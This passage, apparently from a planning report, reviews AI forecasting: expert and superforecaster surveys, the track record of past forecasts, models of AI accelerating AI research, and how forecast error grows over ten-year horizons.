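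The medians also hide a wide spread. When the researchers pooled the economists' full ranges, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050 under rapid progress. The pooled range is more useful than the median for a ministry's stress test.

The groups disagreed more about policy than about the economy. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining grants for displaced workers, 62.3% supported more generous unemployment insurance and 37.4% supported a universal basic income. Only 13.7% wanted a federal job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. Economists had rated the job guarantee the best of the six proposed policies for raising participation, so they must object to it for other reasons. They gave none of the six more than a 15% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. A ministry can use these answers to judge how popular the measures would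 be, but not whether they would work.

### Why the economists disagree

Economists could differ about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues separated the two by splitting the variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

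They then divided each part into disagreement among forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about what happens within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about which scenario will occur made up 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

If this is right, better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to settle the argument about growth. Evidence on how firms adopt AI and what happens to displaced workers would help more. LEAP's February 2026 results offer some support, because its members gave rapid progress a higher probability than the surveyed economists had, yet made much the same economic forecasts.

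The 0.3% probably understates disagreement about AI. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misses disagreement over which of those two is coming. Each scenario also combines office work with robotics, so two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different capabilities. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but think its effect is small, because respondents' written explanations were broadly consistent. They also note that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts towards historical values.

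### Putting conditional forecasts to work

Conditional forecasts let planners use their own view of AI progress while keeping the panel's view of the economy. Weighting the three forecasts of labour's share in 2050 by the economists' probabilities gives 0.39 × 52% + 0.47 × 50% + 0.14 × 45% ≈ 50%, the same as their overall forecast. A ministry that gives rapid progress a 50% chance and splits the rest evenly would get 48%. This is approximate because it averages medians, but the ministry can see that the difference comes from its view of AI progress.

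The ministry can also prepare a budget for each scenario and decide later which one applies. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives a labour share in 2036 of about 54% under slow progress and 50% under rapid progress. Before using those figures as triggers, the ministry should check that its own data define labour's share the same way the survey does. The survey's starting value was 55.5% for 2025, while the official share for nonfarm businesses was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, so either the share has fallen very fast or the definitions differ.

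Other panels supply conditional forecasts for narrower risks. LEAP's median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. An insurer could price both cases now. But a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, so the difference isn't purely the effect of AI. Nobody will be able to score most conditional forecasts, because their conditions will never come true.

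### Forecasts that have come due

The 2022 tournament provides the longest record on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, as the table shows. The MATH benchmark uses competition mathematics problems, MMLU uses exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY uses questions about long texts.

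| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Median forecasts matched the rule's accuracy, but there was no evidence that they beat it. Where a measured trend exists, a planner should therefore ask why a panel departs from it before accepting its forecast.

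LEAP's experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. At the end of 2025, their median forecast for the top score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, though the sample was small and that score meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

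In the eighth survey, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 3.1 hours. That model alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the growth that the median expert had expected over eight months.

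The 3.4-hour forecast follows from the old trend, in which a 1.5-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 3.4 hours by the end of December. METR had been publishing faster doubling rates since January. The experts also didn't expect the first eight-hour horizon until 2030, although reaching it would take only 1.2 more doublings after 2026. They seem to have assumed that progress would slow abruptly, but there was little sign of that in the data. METR's November results suggest that the 80% horizon is now around five hours, well above the forecast.

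Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, a famous question with a $1 million reward. A year later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated solution to one of them, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The solution shows that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

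A 60% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, which isn't bad. The panel's shorter-range forecasts were much worse. The median expert gave only a 10% chance by 2027, which scores 0.81, and 20% by 2030. The experts thought AI would probably succeed, but expected it to take many years longer than it did. For a ten-year plan, being wrong about the timing can matter as much as being wrong about the event.

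In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked a wider set of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than AI experts had. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. A planner who corrected for the errors on benchmarks by raising every forecast would have made the GDP and employment forecasts less accurate.

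People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, predicting 62% when the result was 82%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their largest miss was on revenue, which is closer than benchmark scores to what the pension fund and the data-centre firm need to predict. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion.

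### How wording changes the answer

An error in LEAP's first report shows how easily a forecast can be misreported. The organisers had asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the best description of 2030. The average answer for rapid was 23%, but the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, and the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

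The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Someone else might see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that every member calls it rapid, and otherwise none will. Both would answer 23%, even though the first person sees no chance of rapid progress. Readers can't recover the probability from these answers, so a plan that used the original figure needs a new one.

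The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016 and found even larger wording effects. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would become fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap is hard to justify. The "every task" date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly bad outcomes.

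Respondents to these surveys give three pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgment calls that can change the headline year, even when the question's wording is fixed. Before using a date from a survey, a planner should find the exact question and check whether a differently worded version got a similar answer.

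### Prediction platforms and AI forecasters

Surveys go out of date between rounds, whereas prediction platforms let many people post probabilities and revise them at any time, or trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million settled questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. However, forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were consistently biased.

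The forecasting platform Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 settled questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated compute, and their economic forecasts were slightly high. About 70% of final predictions beat a forecast that treated every outcome as equally likely, so the forecasters showed some skill, though less than on Metaculus questions in general.

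AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. In a Metaculus contest in summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A data-centre firm could instead ask an AI forecaster every week whether a grid connection will be late. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, so a good record on ordinary questions is not yet a reason to trust AI with the ministry's three scenarios.

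### Which questions to give a panel

Panels are most useful in a ten-year plan for estimating quantities that have no reliable trend, such as labour's share of income under rapid AI progress. Their ranges and written explanations can also reveal possibilities that a planner had missed. They are weaker at predicting when AI will gain particular abilities, and experts have repeatedly given dates that were years too late. A planner also cannot use forecasters' short-range scores to identify the most trustworthy long-range forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on risks over the rest of the century.

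The data-centre firm can use LEAP's forecasts to help estimate future competition. The median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. But the firm still has to work out what customers will pay for ageing chips. Similarly, the pension fund can infer little about returns at today's share price from the panel's forecast of leading AI companies' value per employee, which could rise because a company cuts staff.

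Either planner could commission a small panel on its own question and ask for separate answers under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Asking the same people each year would distinguish changes in their views from changes in the panel's membership. A large revision would be a good reason to review the plan, but planners would need other triggers too, because LEAP's experts have often raised their forecasts only after AI had already passed them.

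## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Expert panels have often predicted that AI would gain abilities years later than it did. Such errors could grow as AI does more of the work of AI research, because each improvement in AI then helps bring the next one sooner. Capabilities could improve faster than the past trend, and adoption, investment and economic growth might follow. This feedback makes little difference to a two-year plan, but it could decide whether a ten-year plan succeeds.

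### The condition for acceleration

Suppose a developer's computing power stays fixed and only its software improves. Software that is twice as good gets the same results from half the compute. Each doubling has two effects. The next doubling takes more research, as ideas get harder to find. But the AI is also better, so it speeds the research up. If d is the factor by which the required research grows, and s is the factor by which research speeds up, then

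time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d / s

Progress accelerates without extra chips whenever s is greater than d. In the research equation that Whitfill and colleagues used to study compute slowdowns, d is 2^(β/λ), or about 2.1 using the estimate they cite for OpenAI. The table rounds d to 2 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Speed-up per doubling (s) | Next doubling takes | Software gain in two years | Software gain in ten years |
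|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75× | 14% longer | 3.7× | 100× |
| 2× | the same time | 4× | 1,000× |
| 2.5× | 20% less time | 4.9× | no finite value |

After two years the fastest case is only a third ahead of the slowest, but after ten years the cases are far apart. In the last row, the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 9.6, the third 7.7, and so on. These times add up to five years, at which point the formula gives infinite progress. Something would stop real software from improving before then, but the formula can't show what or when.

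The value of s depends partly on how much researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the labour speeds up progress by only 46%, and doubling the speed takes 3.5 times the labour. In this model, if d is 2, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software quality multiplies research labour, human and AI combined, by more than 3.5.

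### From the human brain to research taste

The first well-known model in this line, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, did not include AI speeding up AI research. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, then projected when developers would have that much, counting better algorithms as extra compute. The median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

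Tom Davidson's takeoff model kept the comparison with the brain and added a feedback loop. It splits AI research into many tasks, and software improves faster as AI takes over more of them. With Davidson's original settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson assumed, and with newer data the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, which uses the same method, gives 2034.

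*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a future in which AI research speeds up until superintelligence arrives, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task. In the scenario, AI progresses from automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

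The blogger titotal criticised the forecasting behind the AI 2027 scenario in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Under one option in the timelines model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35. Starting with a horizon a thousand times shorter adds about ten doublings, so it delays the result by only nine months, compared with 40 months if every doubling took four.

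Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but the group still defends the shape of the curve. They argue that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must become vertical at some point. This is a fair argument for an eventual vertical rise, but not for one within a few years. In December 2025 they replaced the model. The group's median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mostly because the new model assumes less help from AI before that point.

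The replacement, the AI Futures Model, has three stages.

1. Coding. The model extends METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. It allows for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for horizons that double faster as they lengthen.
2. Research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers obsolete.
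3. Self-improvement. AI now does all the research. Progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations reach superintelligence within months, while in others progress fizzles out until developers add more compute.

The forecasters run many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. They take only some of these values from data and call the rest "intuitive guesses". They then adjust the results by judgment. Lifland, for instance, moved the model's median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

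### How the medians moved in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians for full automation of coding moved more than two years earlier, or close to it, in eight months.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New data explains only part of the change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's faster trend and strong results from new models. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him so much, and no measurement shows which horizon is right.

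By August the group preferred a different starting point, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version that assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2× today, 20× for full automation and a doubling time of five months. These values put full automation 21 months away, in May 2028. Starting from 1.2×, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, moves the date to May 2029. Starting from 4×, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April, moves it to September 2027. The date therefore varies by 20 months depending on which estimate of present uplift the forecaster uses.

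METR has since tried a more reliable way of measuring uplift. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. The pilot used only one task. It also compared the two models only with each other, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

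### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside one company. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. The team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

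The main public measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

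Outsiders would struggle to see the acceleration from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that those models could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. A sustained acceleration becomes visible when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

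Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

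Anthropic's public statements have been less informative than its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. A planner who relied on the public statement would not have known how close to doubling Anthropic thought it was.

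### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI doubles the pace of AI progress, it may be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this multiple in three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute and software, and only software has accelerated. If each had supplied half of past growth, software's contribution would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the total to double, so software would have to improve three times as fast. If software had supplied two-thirds, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
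2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that compute for experiments has not grown any faster than before. The speed of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by 2² to 3², or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Since Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that AI must be multiplying labour by about ten.

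Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That would be much more valuable than having ten times as many staff, because the extra people would have to coordinate with each other.

Anthropic's employees report an uplift of about 12×, which is consistent with the calculation. But this is weak confirmation, because Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The calculation also magnifies errors in its starting value. If software and compute had contributed equally to past growth, METR's range of 1.3× to 3× would give anywhere from 2.6 to 25 times the labour after the second step.

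Tadepalli challenges the assumption about experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments had grown together, each would have needed to grow only by a factor of 2 to 3 to explain the same software progress. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then be less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because the compute used for experiments is separate from that used for the main training runs.

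### Shorter timelines or an explosion

An intelligence explosion would require AI progress to keep accelerating after AI had taken over the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's results are much more informative about when AI will take over the research than about what would happen next. Anthropic's AI is better at research than Davidson had thought and is improving faster, so full automation is probably closer. For progress to then accelerate on fixed compute, better AI has to add a lot of research labour, that labour has to produce more research, and the research has to produce better AI.

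Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger and the third slightly stronger. The second is harder to judge. Some economists have argued that extra labour hardly helps when compute is scarce, and Davidson thinks a doubling of progress from labour alone is enough to rule out the strongest version of that view. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. Davidson concludes that either outcome is possible. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

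If Tadepalli is right, the case against strong bottlenecks is weaker, because that case depends on labour having accelerated while compute did not. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis, and the finding covers only one year of a ten-year plan.

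The AI Futures Project drew a stronger conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which estimates that AI alone has sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous pace. Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in its most aggressive forecast. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

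In part of its analysis, the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7× figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The February date deserves little weight because, in the simulations behind it, AI usually has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much to the most important work on its own. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, the dates moved later.

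Other researchers expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, four years after a ten-year plan made today would end.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that changes in people and organisations will mostly determine how fast AI affects society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is not evidence against their view. If they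 are right, AI research could speed up dramatically while the ministry's tax base changed slowly.

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The two groups disagreed far more about extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts gave each of four such events a probability above 18%, and the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The sample was tiny, but the results suggest that people could agree on the speed of AI research and still disagree about what a government should prepare for.

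### How far the dates can carry a plan

The AI Futures Model's dates are too unstable to base a ten-year commitment on. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for automated coding ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both used the same model and had access to the same public evidence. Most of the difference comes from their judgments about quantities that nobody has measured well.

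The group's record over shorter periods is better than those ranges suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Most expert panels, by contrast, predicted slower progress than occurred. On the group's reading of METR's report, by November 2026 AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and a year of roughly accurate predictions is weak evidence about the explosion itself, for which there is no data yet.

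These models are more useful for finding the assumptions that decide the outcome. The most important are how much labour AI adds to research, how far a shortage of compute for experiments limits that labour, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better evidence on any of them would be a stronger reason to change a plan than a new median date. Some of this evidence may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how much of the company's research AI performs and how it allocates compute. Regular figures from several developers would help test Tadepalli's objection and could serve as triggers.

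Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, and warns against both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if it takes longer. For the finance ministry, this means preparing one budget in which AI takes over AI research before 2030 and another in which people still do much of it in 2036. The pension fund needs to survive both cases, and the data-centre firm should check whether it could repay its loans in each. Faster software progress might raise demand for the firm's old chips by making each one more useful, or lower their price by letting customers do the same work with fewer chips.

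## Measuring how forecast error grows over ten years

Forecasters with the same evidence can disagree by years about when AI will take over AI research, and some of the growth rates used in other AI forecasts have changed within months. A planner therefore needs a range around any central forecast, and needs to know how much that range should widen with each year ahead. The best evidence for this is the size of the errors in past forecasts.

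### Testing a method on the past

Hindcasting means making a forecast as of a past date and comparing it with what happened. The forecaster hides all data after that date, applies the method and records the error one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. Repeating this from other dates shows how fast the error grows as the method forecasts further ahead. The test is fair only if the forecaster settles on the method beforehand and uses the figures available at the time, not later revisions.

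AI's short history limits hindcasting. METR's time horizons start in 2019, which gives at most eight yearly values by 2026. A method that needs six values to estimate a trend can make only three hindcasts, none more than two years ahead. Nobody can test a ten-year forecast of this kind directly, so planners have to use error rates from technologies with longer records.

Even one short hindcast can be informative. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forum post by ryan_greenblatt from that month, gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically and about 135 days in 2025. Over the next 15 months, the historical rate would have raised the horizon to about 10 hours and the 2025 rate to about 24 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours in November 2026. The 2025 rate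 came much closer, but METR had changed its tasks, and one success doesn't show that recent trends usually forecast best.

### How ordinary noise accumulates

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tests cost forecasts against historical data for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. It covers 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each made from six years of data.

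Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it. The forecaster estimates the trend by averaging recent yearly changes and extends it. The variance of the forecast error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, because the same small mistake repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m. A forecast that reaches further ahead than its data go back therefore owes most of its error to a badly measured trend.

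The square root of the variance gives a typical error in logarithms, and raising e to that power turns it into a factor. With K = 0.2 and m = 10, the variance one year ahead is 0.04 × 1.1 = 0.044. Its square root is 0.21, and e^0.21 is about 1.2. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, which gives a factor of about 2.4. If the model is right, about two-thirds of outcomes fall within that factor of the forecast. For a projected hundredfold improvement over ten years, the actual improvement would then probably be between 41-fold and 245-fold. With only three years of data, the range would be 27-fold to 373-fold.

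These ranges are probably too narrow, for three reasons.

- Good years tend to follow good years, so shocks build up faster than the simple formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond found squared errors about twice as large as it predicts. Doubling the variance raises the ten-year factor from 2.4 to 3.5.
- A forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same few years as the trend. This multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is about 1.3 when m = 10 but has no finite value when m = 3. With three years of data, a planner should take K from similar technologies.
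- Technologies that improve faster are also noisier. K was 0.15 for solar panels, 0.24 for transistors, 0.38 for memory chips and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With ten years of data, the ten-year error factor is about 2 for solar panels and 41 for DNA sequencing. AI time horizons have grown much faster than any of these technologies improved, so their K may be larger still.

In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors grew with forecast distance roughly as the formula predicts, and forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Using more years of data, up to at least 16, reduced the errors. However, the sample excludes 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last, so the results probably make trends look somewhat too dependable.

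The main alternative to extending a trend over time is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. It forecast best of the six such laws that Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the errors from Wright's law usually have the same direction and similar size as those from extending a trend, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right and gives a planner little reason to narrow the range.

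### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes the underlying trend stays the same, but the doubling time METR reported fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. The table compares the effect of that change with the effect of ordinary noise at K = 0.2. The last column divides the forecast from the faster trend by the forecast from the slower one, with both starting from the same horizon.

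| Years ahead | Typical error, 10 years of data | Typical error, 3 years of data | Gap between the two trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 3.1× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 1.6× | 29× |
| 5 | 1.7× | 2.1× | 270× |
| 10 | 2.4× | 3.7× | 75,000× |

Over ten years, the faster trend doubles 33.3 times and the slower one 17.1 times, so the gap between them is a factor of 2^16.2, or about 75,000. Even with a larger K, noise would not explain a gap of this size, because K would have to be 2.5 for a typical ten-year error to be that large with ten years of data. At that value, a typical shock would multiply or divide the horizon by 12 in a single year.

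Starting from 27 hours, the slower trend gives a horizon of about 2,000 working years in 2036 and the faster trend gives about 146 million, both longer than any task that anyone could set.

Even a 10% error in the doubling time, slightly more than ErnestScribbler's reanalysis produced, would make the ten-year forecast eight times too high if the true figure were 3.96 months instead of 3.6.

Forecasters also struggle to predict when a trend will change. After METR's January 2026 update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about 10× a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on compute. In November, METR's rate was still about 10× a year. Limits on compute or something else could still slow progress, or AI research done by AI could speed it up again, so a ten-year range has to allow for both.

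Forecasters can use a technology's history, where it is long enough, to choose the alternative trends. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch costs, finds that progress sped up around 2010. Its central forecast assumes that the total mass launched into orbit keeps growing at its average rate since around 2010. A more cautious case uses average growth over the past 30 years, and a more optimistic one uses average growth over the past 10. This method can only produce rates similar to past ones, so a planner who expects AI to automate research would need to add a faster case.

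### Long-range accuracy in other fields

Little evidence exists on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for past forecasts to score and concluded that we can learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", for example, did not define "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and most exercises included no simple method to compare the forecasts with. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies had gone back to check their forecasts.

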